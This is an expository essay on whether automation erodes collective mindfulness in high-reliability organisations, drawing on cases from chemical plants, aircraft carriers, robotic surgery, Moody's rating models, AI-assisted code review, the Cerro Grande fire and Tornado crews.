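# Automation, work routines and collective mindfulness in high-reliability organisations

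## High-reliability organisations and the argument that automation threatens them

A high-reliability organisation runs a hazardous, complex operation for long periods with very few serious failures. The usual examples are airlines, air traffic control, nuclear power stations and aircraft carriers. Researchers who have spent time inside such organisations credit much of this reliability to collective mindfulness, a group's practice of noticing small discrepancies, interpreting them with care and acting on them early. People often notice these discrepancies during ordinary work, such as adjusting a valve or reading back a setting. Machines have been taking over this work for decades, which raises the question of whether people will still notice discrepancies when they no longer do the work themselves.

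Bainbridge (1983) observed in *Ironies of Automation* that control room operators who adjust a chemical plant by hand may come in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process is doing. By the time they take over, they are working mainly from expectations about where the process is heading and what they will probably have to do about it, rather than from a set of readings.

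An automatic controller may well make the adjustments better than an operator, which is usually why the company bought it. The incoming operator can start exactly when the shift begins, since there is little to take over. Suppose a cooling line is slowly clogging. An operator working by hand would have to open the valve a little further every hour, and would start to wonder why. The controller opens the valve too, but the temperature on the screen stays flat until the valve can open no further. Bainbridge called this "camouflage", because the controller counteracts the drift and no trend shows until the process is beyond control. She thought making operators keep a log was a weak remedy, because people can write numbers down without taking them in. She also knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present through the night shift, or the operators switched the process to manual.

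### The Berkeley project

The idea of a high-reliability organisation comes from the University of California, Berkeley. In 1984, according to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*, three academics there began to study organisations that did dangerous work every day and had few accidents. They were Todd La Porte, a political scientist and former Marine Corps pilot; Karlene Roberts, a psychologist; and Gene Rochlin, a physicist. Karl Weick, an organisation theorist then at the University of Texas, soon joined them. Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, her history of the field, that they looked for organisations that had every opportunity to fail and had not, rather than starting from disasters.

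The team chose the US Navy's newest aircraft carriers, the Federal Aviation Administration's air traffic control system, and Pacific Gas and Electric, a Californian utility. Roberts gives the utility's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant as the third site, whereas Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, name its electricity grid. Questionnaires were of little use because researchers have to know roughly what goes on in a place before they can write sensible questions about it, so the team went to sea to observe. Bourrier, in *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project*, credits this kind of fieldwork with reviving the study of high-risk organisations, particularly of their normal operations.

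Their observations on the carriers did not fit the theory they had brought with them. Much of the crew was young and inexperienced, almost all of it turned over about every forty months, and half the officers left each year. Formally, the ship was a steep military hierarchy, yet the lowest-ranking sailor on the flight deck had the authority and the duty to stop flight operations at once if something looked wrong, and superiors did not punish him if he was wrong.

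Roberts concedes that the field has never agreed on a definition of a high-reliability organisation, and relies instead on six criteria that Rochlin drew up in 1993. The organisation has to stay reliable or lose permission to operate. It also has to deliver a high level of service. It cannot easily trade a little safety for a little capacity. It is reluctant to learn its main tasks by trial and error, because it fears that the first error could be catastrophic. It must manage its technology in real time, responding to events that it can foresee only in outline. If either safety or service slips, people outside notice almost immediately. These criteria describe the pressure on an organisation and do not require a good safety record, which is why some researchers prefer to call these organisations "reliability seeking".

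A more awkward problem, which Roberts also admits, is that most studies still begin by choosing organisations that the researchers already believe to be reliable, and then describe what goes on there. This is reasonable for getting ideas, but it doesn't reliably establish which practice produced the record, since less reliable organisations might do the same things. Flight Safety Australia reports that the US Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015. But those are counts of naval aircraft destroyed, not adjusted for how many were flying, and in the decades after the Second World War the Navy also introduced the angled flight deck, an optical landing aid and radar control of approaches. Attentive crews and better machinery both deserve some of the credit for the fall, but it is impossible to tell from these two figures how much each contributed.

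### Reliability as a "dynamic non-event"

In *Organizational Culture as a Source of High Reliability* (1987), Weick called reliability a "dynamic non-event", the phrase of his that later writers quote most. James Reason, a psychologist who studied human error, explains it in *Individual and Collective Mindfulness*. Reliability is dynamic because people keep the process within safe limits by adjusting it from moment to moment. It is a non-event because people pay little attention to a safe outcome, however much work went into it, whereas an accident leads to an inquiry.

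The arresting gear on an aircraft carrier is a good example. When an aircraft lands, a hook on its tail catches a cable, and four engines below deck control how hard the cable pulls. Separate teams set each engine by hand for the weight and speed of the incoming aircraft. As many as a dozen people around the ship may be following the settings over the communications net. According to Rochlin and colleagues, the experienced ones mainly monitor for deviations and react almost instantly to anything that does not belong. In April 1987, with the researchers aboard, the USS *Enterprise* completed its 250,000th arrested landing. Those landings had required about a million settings, and no recorded setting error had cost an aircraft. Experienced personnel estimated that there had been six or seven serious errors across the fleet in twenty years.

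A setting error that somebody corrects in time is not a reportable incident, so the Navy kept no record of such errors, and nobody knows how many the listeners caught. A manager going through the files would find a million correct settings and no evidence that the dozen people on the net were needed.

Reason thinks that managers of hazardous systems draw the wrong lesson from such files. They see human variability as the source of error and try to limit it with written procedures, automation and layers of defences. But variability also includes the timely adjustments that keep an imperfect system going, so Reason thinks a manager who eliminates it removes one of the system's most important safeguards. This is close to the argument against automation, though Reason objects to rigid procedures as much as to machines.

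### Normal accidents

In 1984, five years after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the sociologist Charles Perrow had concluded, more pessimistically, that serious accidents are inescapable in some systems. *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow's encyclopaedia summary of his theory, sorts systems by two properties. A system has interactive complexity when its parts connect in so many ways that two or more small failures can combine in a way that no designer, procedure or training course anticipated. It has tight coupling when its processes run fast, in a fixed order and with little slack, so that one failure sets off the next before anyone can step in. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so when part of it fails, people understand what is happening. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so it can replace a dean, for example. Nuclear plants have both properties,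 and Perrow calls a serious accident in such a system "normal" because the design makes it inescapable, however rare it is. At Three Mile Island four failures coincided. Three of them had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of them alone, but together the failures produced readings that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training, and over half the core melted.

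Rochlin and colleagues, the Berkeley group, open their article by granting that the idea of normal accidents is well grounded, then point to a few organisations that seem to escape them. The two camps have argued ever since about whether good organisation can prevent such accidents indefinitely. A dilemma that Perrow describes matters more to the question of automation than this debate does. Tight coupling calls for central control because there is no time for discussion. But complexity calls for decentralised control because, even in Perrow's pessimistic view, only the operators close to the process can make sense of an unexpected interaction between small failures. He doubts that an organisation can have both at once.

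### What automation can take over

*Automation* (2003), a chapter of the FAA's human factors design standard, defines automation as the "independent accomplishment of a function by a device or system" where a human used to do the job. This definition covers devices as different as thermostats and autopilots, so it helps to specify which function the machine has taken over. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) distinguish four, and a control room can have examples of all four.

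The first function is gathering information. Sensors send pressures and temperatures to a screen, so nobody has to walk over to a gauge. The second is interpreting that information. When dozens of alarms go off together, a program groups them and picks out the probable cause. The third is deciding. For example, a computer may work out which of several remedies suits the fault, then either recommend it to the operator or select it itself. The fourth is acting, and the plainest example is automatic shutdown.

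An organisation can automate one of these and leave the rest alone, as the Navy did on its carriers in the 1980s. Operators read sophisticated radar but logged what they saw with grease pencils, and teams below deck still set the arresting gear by hand. Rochlin and colleagues report that the Navy was eager for new technology that clearly improved reliability but resisted adopting technology just because it was new.

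No one seriously proposes that people should do all four everywhere. Bainbridge points out that some failures, as in a pressurised water reactor, develop within seconds and leave a person no time to work out what is wrong. She argues that these need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, and that the plant should not be built if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. The argument against automation is therefore about the large remainder of slower, more ordinary work that people could do and used to do.

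### The argument in four premises

Stated in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Automating a task changes the whole routine around it, and not only the task.
2. Collective mindfulness depends on members who meet operations at first hand.
3. People who supervise machines notice less and lose skill.
4. No other arrangement makes good the loss.

Therefore, highly automated organisations cannot stay mindful.

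In premise 1, a routine is a recognisable, repeated pattern of interdependent actions that several people carry out. Parasuraman and colleagues write that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", and can create new demands for coordination. In the chemical plant, the company meant to automate the valve, but workers came in early because of the valve, and this put two shifts in the same room for half an hour. If the premise is right, a manager cannot tell from a task description what a machine will replace.

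The second premise draws on the Berkeley group's observations. Roberts insists that these organisations stay reliable not only through mechanical control, backup systems and "gee whiz" technology but also by making everyone mindful of their surroundings and of what they may be missing. Sensitivity to operations is accordingly one of the five processes into which Weick and his co-authors later divided collective mindfulness. An anecdote from Woods and Hollnagel suggests that first-hand contact might be hard to replace because designers cannot be asked to display cues that operators cannot name. In the year after Three Mile Island, observers watched nuclear operators deal with faults in a full-scale training simulator. One operator would move over to the reactor displays, and the observers could not tell how he knew to check them. When they asked, they got only vague answers.

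Premise 3 contains two claims, and either could be true without the other. The first is that supervisors lose situation awareness, their grasp of what is happening and what is likely to come next. The second is that people lose skills they no longer practise because a machine does the work. Bainbridge made both claims in 1983. She also suspected that the first automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire. If so, the damage would appear years after the machines were introduced, and the plants' early record would look excellent.

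All of this concerns individuals, but the conclusion is about organisations. A group might stay alert even if each member notices a little less, for instance by having more members look. Premise 2 is meant to close that gap by making the group's alertness depend on what particular people encounter in their own work.

The argument depends most on premise 4. The first three premises establish only a loss, and organisations often make up for losses. They can train operators in a simulator, add a second person to check the first, put alarms on the automation, or hand the controls back for part of each shift. Bainbridge herself recommended several of these measures, so her paper supports premise 3 without committing her to premise 4. Premise 4 rules out every such arrangement, so a single one that worked reliably would refute it. A weaker premise, that most such arrangements fall short, would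 not support the "cannot" in the conclusion, but it would still show that automation makes mindfulness harder and more expensive to maintain.

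## What a routine is and what automation does to it

According to premise 1, automating a task changes the whole routine around it. This would usually be false if a routine were just a list of steps, because a manager could automate one step and leave the others unchanged. Many scholars have thought of routines in roughly this way. Feldman and Rafaeli (2002) list writers from the 1950s onwards who compared routines to computer programs, although some of them also noticed that routines adapt or mutate.

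### Ostensive and performative aspects

In *Reconceptualizing Organizational Routines as a Source of Flexibility and Change*, Feldman and Pentland (2003) set out to explain why routines change as well as persist. They adapted the sociologist Bruno Latour's distinction between the ostensive and the performative. The ostensive aspect of a routine is people's general understanding of it, roughly what they would tell a visitor who asked how things are done. The performative aspect is what particular people do at a particular time and place.

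The operators at Bainbridge's chemical plant had a handover routine. An operator might describe it as the next shift coming in early, watching the process for a while and then taking over. Suppose one night the incoming operator is late, and the outgoing one leaves a note about a sticky valve instead of waiting. Everyone would still recognise this as a handover, though it doesn't match the description.

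The two aspects affect each other. Operators use the general idea to decide what to do on a shift, and to justify it afterwards if someone complains. But if the note proves useful, others may start leaving notes, and after a year a handover without one seems careless, even though no manager required it. *Organizational Routines as a Source of Continuous Change* (Feldman, 2000) had already described routines that changed in this way, as participants responded to the results of earlier rounds.

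Automation affects the small departures from a routine because they come from the people who carry out its steps. An automated controller does its part the same way each time until an engineer reprograms it.

### Habits, procedures and software

A habit belongs to one person, whereas a routine needs several people whose actions depend on one another. An operator who taps a gauge before reading it has a habit. If a colleague listens for the tap and then writes down the reading, the two have the beginnings of a routine. Neither habits nor routines have to be thoughtless. Feldman, Pentland and colleagues recount in the *Cambridge Handbook of Routine Dynamics* that the philosopher John Dewey separated intelligent habit from "dead or mindless habit", which he treated as a pathological extreme.

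A written procedure describes a routine, but what people actually do can differ a lot from it. Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, points out that management's rules take effect only to the extent that they become part of everyday practice. Practice depends more on conventions, which develop gradually because a group finds that they solve its coordination problems. Two hospitals could therefore adopt the same procedure, word for word, and end up with different routines.

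Software is harder to separate from a routine because it carries out some of the steps. But people still decide when to run it, what to enter and what to do when the output looks absurd. *Algorithmic Routines and Dynamic Inertia* (Omidvar, Safavi and Glaser, 2022) therefore uses the term "algorithmic routine" for the whole mixture of people, tools, theories and actions, including the algorithm.

Repetition takes effort. Feldman, Pentland and colleagues (2016) draw attention in *Beyond Routines as Things* to the work people do to make action look routine. Setting the arresting gear on the aircraft carriers looked like the same operation repeated a million times, but a dozen people were listening on the communications net to keep it the same.

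### Why designing a tool does not design the work

Pentland and Feldman (2008), in *Designing routines*, start from a software implementation that failed. They think that managers who introduce a new system often specify an artefact, such as a program, a form or a checklist, and wrongly assume that the pattern of work they have in mind will follow. The participants produce that pattern, each responding to what the others do, and the artefact is only one influence on them. They can ignore it, work around it or use it for something else, so a project can deliver exactly the software specified and still not produce the intended routine. Pentland and Feldman suggest that designers map the sequences of action that people might follow, including the variations, and design from those.

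This argument partly supports premise 1, because it suggests that a company that automates one task may get changes elsewhere that it didn't plan. But it also means that nobody can infer from the machine alone that a routine has gone, without looking at the actual workplace. The chemical plant's operators might keep coming in early after the controller arrives, because they like to have coffee with the previous shift.

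### What changes around the automated task

Automation removes some steps from a routine and adds others. If a sensor sends the pressure to a screen, nobody walks to the gauge or passes the pump on the way. Herrmann notes that handing tasks to AI can create new sub-tasks for people as well as remove old ones. Someone has to enter data in the form the machine requires, watch its output and deal with the cases it can't handle, as nurses do when a barcode won't scan on a medication round.

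The work may also spread across more routines. Timmer and Safavi (2024), in *Organizing complexity*, followed an algorithmic routine as it expanded and found that it split into three interdependent routines. The people involved deliberately limited how much the performances varied. To do this, they needed both background familiarity with the work and the ability to detach themselves from it completely and analyse it.

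Lost contact between people is harder to spot on a process chart. Feldman and Rafaeli argue that routines connect people, who through these connections come to share an understanding of what to do and how it fits into the organisation's wider work. A step that produces nothing of value by itself may be the only reason two people talk. An efficiency consultant who removed it would see the saving immediately but might never notice the lost contact.

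Learners are especially exposed, because they often start with the steps that are easiest to give to a machine.

### Surgical trainees and the robot

Matt Beane, a researcher at the University of California, Santa Barbara, studied how surgeons learn to operate with robots. For *Shadow Learning* (2018), he compared robotic with traditional surgery in a two-year ethnography at five sites and conducted interviews about surgical learning at 13 leading American teaching hospitals.

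In open surgery the approved way of learning worked well. A resident, a qualified doctor training in a speciality, helps the surgeon with the operation and takes on more of it as their skill grows. In robotic surgery the surgeon moves the instruments from a console. The assistant at the bedside places the ports through which the instruments enter, docks the robot and swaps instruments on its arms. This is real work, but little of it is operating. To operate, the resident has to take over the controls, and the surgeon can take them back at any moment. One resident told Beane, who recounts it on Medical Xpress (2018), that a trainee who lost control of the robot felt like a child "in the corner with a dunce cap". During an open operation, the same trainee would still have had something to do.

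Beane told UC Santa Barbara that residents get "ten to twenty times less practice". Very few of the residents he studied learned robotic surgery well and the others struggled, yet all of them finished their residencies with full legal and professional authority to perform it. American surgeons performed more than 693,000 robot-assisted operations in 2017, up 73% in five years.

The residents who did learn bent the rules. They specialised in robotics early, at the expense of their general training, and rehearsed away from the patient when their teachers expected them to learn on the job. They also operated near the limit of their ability with little supervision, although policy called for plenty. Beane's doctoral thesis, *Operating in the shadows*, describes this as "productive deviance". A hospital that checked only its written training policy would have missed both the problem and how some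 residents got round it.

It is debatable whether any of this counts as automation, because the FAA's definition requires a machine to perform a function independently, and the surgical robot moves when the surgeon moves. The robot is a poor example of a machine replacing an expert, since the surgeon still operates but needs much less help from an assistant. It is still a rather good example of premise 1, because the hospitals bought a better instrument for senior surgeons and the residents' work changed most.

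The damage is not inherent to the robot, though. CU Anschutz reports that University of Colorado residents who have trained as bedside assistants now also get practice time at the console. One resident valued the practice because it was "low stakes" and showed where she might be struggling. The sessions restore some of the hours at the controls, but not the experience of a resident and a surgeon operating side by side.

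### How an algorithmic routine hardened at Moody's

Feldman and Pentland argued against the idea that routines make organisations inert. But Omidvar and colleagues found that a routine did make the credit rating agency Moody's inert in the years before the 2008 financial crisis. They used official investigations, including interviews with 19 current or former employees, and more than 600 pages of the firm's documents.

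Moody's used the routine to rate residential mortgage-backed securities, which are bundles of thousands of home loans that the issuer divides into slices, or tranches, of differing risk. The issuer sent a spreadsheet of the loans, and an analyst ran it through a model that estimated the likely losses and the cushion against loss a tranche would need to get the top rating, AAA. After talking to the issuer, the analyst made a recommendation, and a committee discussed the deal and voted. In 2003 Moody's introduced a more sophisticated model called M3, and the committee relied more and more on its output.

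Moody's responded to changes in the market by feeding in new economic data every quarter and building another version of M3 for subprime loans, which go to riskier borrowers. Omidvar and colleagues call this "dynamic inertia", because the firm kept making adjustments but left the important assumptions unchanged. Moody's took the subprime model's economic simulation straight from M3 and based its loss curves on the history of safer loans. Its analysts kept trusting lenders' data even as lenders stopped asking borrowers for full documents.

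Moody's built its simulation of 1,250 economic scenarios from a history in which house prices had fallen in individual states but never nationally, and each simulated quarter started from the one before. The scenarios therefore stayed fairly close to the recent past. National prices then fell by nearly 40%. Different specialists looked after different parts of the model, and no one was in charge of the whole. One member of a senior credit committee recalled that the declining quality of the loans never reached the committee's agenda. By mid-2008 Moody's had downgraded 83% of AAA-rated mortgage-backed tranches.

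The quarterly adjustments at Moody's hid a growing problem, as the controller did on the clogging cooling line. The ratings stayed steady for years while the underlying loans got worse.

It is less clear how much the algorithm was to blame. Omidvar and colleagues chose Moody's because it was an extreme case, and the firm had commercial reasons not to look too closely, since rating these securities was a growing business. Its staff also kept considerable discretion. On one Citigroup deal the committee accepted a smaller cushion than the subprime model had indicated, and Moody's downgraded many of Citigroup's tranches less than a year later. The case is still a useful warning about premise 1, because the visible routine survived. The committee went on meeting and voting, so an observer with a list of steps would have found a person at every point where the routine called for judgement.

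### Resistance at a European utility

An organisation's own people can also block the change early on. *Digital transformation in high-reliability organizations* (2023), a long-term study of a major European utility, describes a conflict between the company's identity as a high-reliability organisation and the digital transformation it was under market pressure to make. The IT staff came to see the transformation as a threat and began to protect themselves against it, which could eventually derail the whole effort. In her doctoral thesis, *Navigating the Tensions of Digital Transformation in High Reliability Organizations*, Kersten-Poláková (2021) found that employees did this particularly when the plans clashed with the organisation's risk culture or with the interests of individuals and groups.

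A technician who delays a new control system because nobody has tested it under full load is doing what a reliable organisation needs. Another may delay it because it would shrink his department. The two delays look the same to an impatient executive, and a programme to "overcome resistance" would suppress both. *Digital transformation of work* (2026), an ethnography of the human resources function at a large car manufacturer, supports a more patient approach. It attributes failed transformations to organisations not evaluating and addressing the inertia they meet, rather than to the inertia itself.

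The utility study is about IT staff, so it can't establish how control-room operators would react. It does show that automation changes routines, and that people with established routines and a strong idea of what their organisation is for can also change the automation or stop it.

### Code review under a target to double output

Code review is a routine in which programmers check one another's work. A developer proposes a change, called a pull request. A colleague reads it, perhaps comments or asks for revisions, and approves it before it goes into the shared code. Review catches defects and spreads knowledge of the code through the team.

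*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines this routine under pressure at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from about 21 pull requests a month in early 2025, before the order, to about 44 in April 2026. Some of the increase may have had other causes. By the study's main estimate, which compares developers with colleagues in the same month, AI raised output to about one and a half times what it would otherwise have been.

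The target was about output. But the company's total volume of pull requests tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with. This is what happened to review, according to He and colleagues:

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |
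| Reviewed with a comment written by a person | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The percentages don't show how much the volume of changes had grown. If it tripled over the same period, the number of changes on which a person commented actually rose by around two-thirds, and the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, and handled the extra load by approving more changes without comment.

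Allowing for author, month and size, AI-written code changes were no less likely than others to get a human review, and they drew about 9% more comments. Human review thinned across the routine as a whole, and some of this was deliberate, because late in the study the company began sending changes through AI review and automatic approval.

The share of changes that developers later reverted, or undid, did not rise, which is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. He and colleagues caution, however, that reverts miss many defects, incidents and maintenance problems. Developers can revert a faulty change only after someone notices the fault, so a low revert rate could reflect good code or inattentive readers. The rate also does not measure whether developers still learn their colleagues' code by reading it.

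The evidence from open-source projects is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI research and development repositories from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI, much as they had in early 2024. The rate for AI-written changes was typically lower, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but weighting the figures by contributor removed this gap. The big drop was among "fleet operators", whose review rate fell below 30%. That group's rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before the analysis could detect any AI-written changes, so some of these contributors were already working with little review.

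### How far premise 1 holds

The word "whole" in premise 1 is too strong. Moody's kept its committee, and reviewers at the software company silently approved about the same share of changes as before. The evidence better supports the claim that automating a task often changes work that nobody set out to automate, sometimes for a person who never touches the machine. It is hard to say how often this happens, because researchers tend to go where something interesting has happened, and few would spend two years observing a machine that fitted in without trouble. The most detailed evidence here also comes from organisations that are not high-reliability organisations in the Berkeley sense.

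The argument probably needs only this weaker version of premise 1, which shows that the routine changes but not yet that anything is lost. Some steps are drudgery, and an organisation can drop them without becoming less alert. Whether collective mindfulness suffers depends on whether people were noticing things during the steps that disappeared. The early arrivals at the chemical plant were noticing things, but someone who used to walk past the pump to read a gauge may or may not have looked at the pump.

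## Collective mindfulness and its dispute with routine

According to premise 2, a group can stay mindful only if some of its members have first-hand contact with operations. But walking past a pump every hour does no good if the person never looks at it, and an engineer in a distant office might spot the same fault from a good set of readings. Whether the premise is true depends on what collective mindfulness consists of.

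Weick and two other organisation theorists, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld, set out the idea of collective mindfulness in 1999. Psych Safety's *Organizing for High Reliability*, a summary of their paper, gives their definition as a rich awareness of "discriminatory detail" coupled to a capacity for action. Discriminatory details are those that distinguish a situation from another that looks much like it. An operator who hears an odd noise in the pump but has no authority to stop it has the awareness but lacks the capacity for action that the definition also requires.

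Earlier Berkeley work had mostly catalogued the conditions under which reliable organisations operate. The 1999 paper described what their members do from moment to moment, and divided it into five processes. In *Managing the Unexpected*, Weick and Sutcliffe (2007) illustrate all five with a fire that got out of control.

### The Cerro Grande fire

On the evening of 4 May 2000, firefighters began a planned burn of 300 acres at Bandelier National Monument in New Mexico. Dead trees and debris had built up in the forests, and a small fire can prevent a much larger one. By midnight some of the crew were exhausted, and Mike Powell, the burn boss, sent them down the mountain. That left six people to hold a surprisingly active fire.

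At three in the morning Powell asked the regional dispatcher for twenty fresh firefighters by seven. The dispatcher couldn't approve the request and said it would have to wait for a supervisor, who came in at seven. A helicopter arrived at half past ten without a water bucket, and the new crew arrived at eleven. At one o'clock that afternoon the fire escaped the planned area, and on Sunday winds of up to 50 miles an hour drove it towards Los Alamos. The fire destroyed 235 homes and 39 laboratory buildings and caused about $1 billion in damage.

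### The five processes

Preoccupation with failure means treating any lapse as a possible symptom of a problem with the whole system. On the Thursday night the crew burned a strip around the edge of the site as a barrier, but they had trouble putting out its inner side, so Powell let it burn inwards. This was a reasonable response to a small problem, but the difficulty was also a sign that the fire was more active than the plan assumed, and letting it burn inwards meant the crew could no longer call off the rest of the burn. Four planned fires nearby had escaped in the previous two weeks. An outsider can look for this process in how an organisation treats people who report their own mistakes. Psych Safety recounts two of the 1999 paper's examples, an engineer who received champagne for admitting a costly error and a sailor who won a commendation for reporting a lost tool, although the report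 grounded every aircraft.

People who are reluctant to simplify are slow to settle on an explanation, especially a familiar one. Powell had rated the burn's complexity in advance by scoring features such as the fuel and the threats to the boundary. He scored them 1, 2 or 3, using a scale that somebody had posted on the internet by mistake, whereas the National Park Service's own scale was 1, 3, 5. On the correct scale, the same judgements would have made the burn moderately to highly complex, and he was not qualified to direct a high-complexity burn. Nobody repeated the rating on the day, most probably because the policy didn't require it. Staff at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant counter this sort of confidence by reminding themselves that they have neither experienced nor worked out every way the plant could fail, according to *Organizing for Reliable Work*, a handout from the Finnish transport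 agency Traficom.

Sensitivity to operations means that managers, as well as front-line workers, pay close attention to what is happening on the front line. On the Friday morning, the dispatcher asked whether the fire had officially escaped, because only then could the office release a fresh crew. The firefighters wanted the crew to keep the fire from escaping. They and the office also argued about who would pay, and the fire kept growing. Premise 2 depends mainly on sensitivity to operations.

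The fourth process, commitment to resilience, concerns containing and recovering from errors that have already happened. This often involves improvising, and people need some slack to do it. The firefighters at Cerro Grande had little slack. They had carried equipment up a ninety-minute climb several times before lighting anything, and by the time help came, those who stayed had been working for close to thirty hours, when their normal limit was sixteen.

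Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld first called the fifth process "underspecification of structures", meaning that an organisation leaves partly open who makes a decision, so that it can pass to whoever knows most about the problem. Weick and Sutcliffe later renamed it deference to expertise. The temporary dispatcher deferred to a supervisor who was not yet at work rather than to the man at the fire. Deference can also go too far. Paul Gleason, a legendary firefighter, took over as burn boss on the Friday, and *Managing the Unexpected* raises the remote possibility that others watched less carefully because they assumed he would see anything that mattered.

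The official board of inquiry was less critical, finding that the judgements were not unreasonable given what people knew before the burn. Either way, Cerro Grande is a difficult case for a simple version of premise 2. The people on the slope had ample first-hand contact with the burn, noticed the trouble and asked for help in time, but the organisation still failed to act on what they had seen.

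### Heedful interrelating

The members of a group can therefore all be alert without the group being alert. Weick and Roberts (1993), in *Collective Mind in Organizations*, had already tried to explain the difference, using flight operations on aircraft carriers. They described a collective mind as a pattern of "heedful interrelations of actions" with three elements. People contribute their own actions, represent the system to themselves as a set of connected actions by themselves and others, and subordinate their actions to that system by fitting them to it.

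A sailor who sets one of the four engines of the arresting gear contributes that setting. His representation includes the pilot on the approach, the teams at the other three engines and the people listening on the net. He subordinates his action to theirs if, for example, he reads the setting back slowly enough for a listener to catch a mistake. If he chose the right number but mumbled it, he would have done his own job correctly but made the deck less safe.

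In this account, alertness lies in how people's actions fit together, so it can decline even when the people and their skills stay the same. An automatic system could make the sailor's contribution, probably more accurately than he does, but it would respond to the rest of the deck only in ways its designers had thought of.

### Four neighbouring ideas

Langemeyer (2019), in *Mindfulness and the psychodynamics in high-reliability-organizations*, treats high reliability as a quality of collective and collaborative work. Meditation, which most people associate with the word "mindfulness", trains one person's attention to present experience. Control room operators who are all practised meditators could still fail to tell the next shift about a sticky valve.

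Weick and his colleagues took the term "mindfulness" from the psychologist Ellen Langer rather than from meditation. For Langer, people are mindful when they draw new distinctions, and mindless when they act on old categories and instructions without checking whether these fit the present case. In an experiment that Langer published with Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz in 1978, a stranger asked to go ahead of people at a photocopier. More people agreed if the stranger added "because I have to make copies", though this explained nothing. The empty reason made no difference when the stranger had a lot of pages to copy, presumably because people then had cause to think about it. Langer's concept describes individuals, and the collective version adds that people have to pass on what they notice and that somebody has to act on it.

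Collective mindfulness consists of things people do. Safety culture is broader because it also includes an organisation's shared values and attitudes towards safety. A company can sincerely value safety even if nobody there asks why a valve has opened further every hour.

Situation awareness is narrower than collective mindfulness. Traficom's handout places it within sensitivity to operations, one of the five processes of collective mindfulness. It also doesn't require a group, since a pilot flying alone can have excellent situation awareness.

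### Whether mindfulness needs routine

Langer and many later writers treated routine as more or less the opposite of mindfulness. Routines exist largely so that people can act without much thought. If this view were complete, automation might even help, because machines would take over the mindless work and leave people free to think.

Levinthal and Rerup (2006), in *Crossing an Apparent Chasm*, argued that mindfulness and routine are less opposed than they look, because mindfulness rests on routines. People facing an unfamiliar situation usually adapt or recombine things the organisation already knows how to do, so an organisation with few routines has little to improvise with. Some routines also support mindfulness by directing attention, as when a nurse tells the next shift what to watch for.

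Levinthal and Rerup also pointed out that outcomes are often ambiguous. Suppose a listener on the carrier's net catches a wrong setting two seconds before a landing. The crew could record this as proof that the checks work, or as a near-disaster. The advice to learn from failure is not much help until somebody has decided whether the event was a failure, and people who want to think well of their ship will tend to decide that it wasn't.

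Weick and Sutcliffe (2006) replied in *Mindfulness and the Quality of Organizational Attention*. They said they were adding to these ideas, but they gave much less importance to putting events into the right category. Drawing on Eastern and Western accounts of mindfulness, they stressed changing the categories, dividing them more finely, examining how people come to apply them and, most of all, depending on them less.

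Eighty-two seconds after the space shuttle *Columbia* launched in January 2003, a burst of debris appeared at the root of its left wing. NASA's managers classed it as "almost in-family", meaning that they had largely analysed and understood that sort of event. They were wrong, and the shuttle broke up on its return. On Levinthal and Rerup's account, the managers put an ambiguous event in the wrong category. Weick and Sutcliffe's reply suggests that the trouble began earlier, when having a category for the debris made looking at it seem less necessary.

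The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because Weick and Sutcliffe can accept that people improvise from routines, and Levinthal and Rerup can accept that people should sometimes distrust their categories. Both views give managers some reason to worry about automation. A company that automates its routines may leave its staff with fewer practised routines to recombine in an emergency. And if a sensor reports every event under one of twenty headings, staff learn only which heading the event was given.

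### The Tornado crews

The Italian Air Force's Tornado crews offer a partial test of whether routine can sustain mindfulness, because they have a written procedure for almost everything. The Tornado is a two-person fighter-bomber. The pilot flies it, while the navigator sits behind, manages the radar and the route, and sees little outside the aircraft. They have different instruments and talk through helmet radios. Researchers interviewed crews and observed them in flight and in simulators.

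The crews follow written procedures for most faults. A pattern of lights on the alarm panel identifies the fault, and each fault has a checklist. Crews memorise the first few actions so that they can stabilise the aircraft while the navigator finds the checklist. Novices did this about as well as veterans.

The difference appeared when no checklist fitted the situation. In one simulator exercise, two crews had to make an emergency landing after a serious system failure, and then lost an engine on the way down. A Tornado normally needs reverse thrust from both engines to slow down, and no procedure covered the two failures together. The novice crew found and followed the engine checklist, then realised they were coming in too fast. They tried to catch the arresting wires on the runway with the tailhook, but the hook bounced over them, and the aircraft ended up leaning on the fence around the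 base. The crew had talked to each other constantly and forgotten to give ground control critical information.

The other crew had around 2,000 flight hours. They shut down the engine and asked ground control to have emergency teams ready. The pilot then remembered a procedure for landing on aircraft carriers, tilted the aircraft as the hook came down, and stopped halfway along the runway with no damage.

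Several officers also told a story about the alarm panel. An engine can overheat so badly that it melts its own sensors and sets off the warning for the other engine. A crew that trusted the panel would shut down its only good engine and send more fuel to the overheating one, which would explode. Experienced crews therefore test the panel before they act on it.

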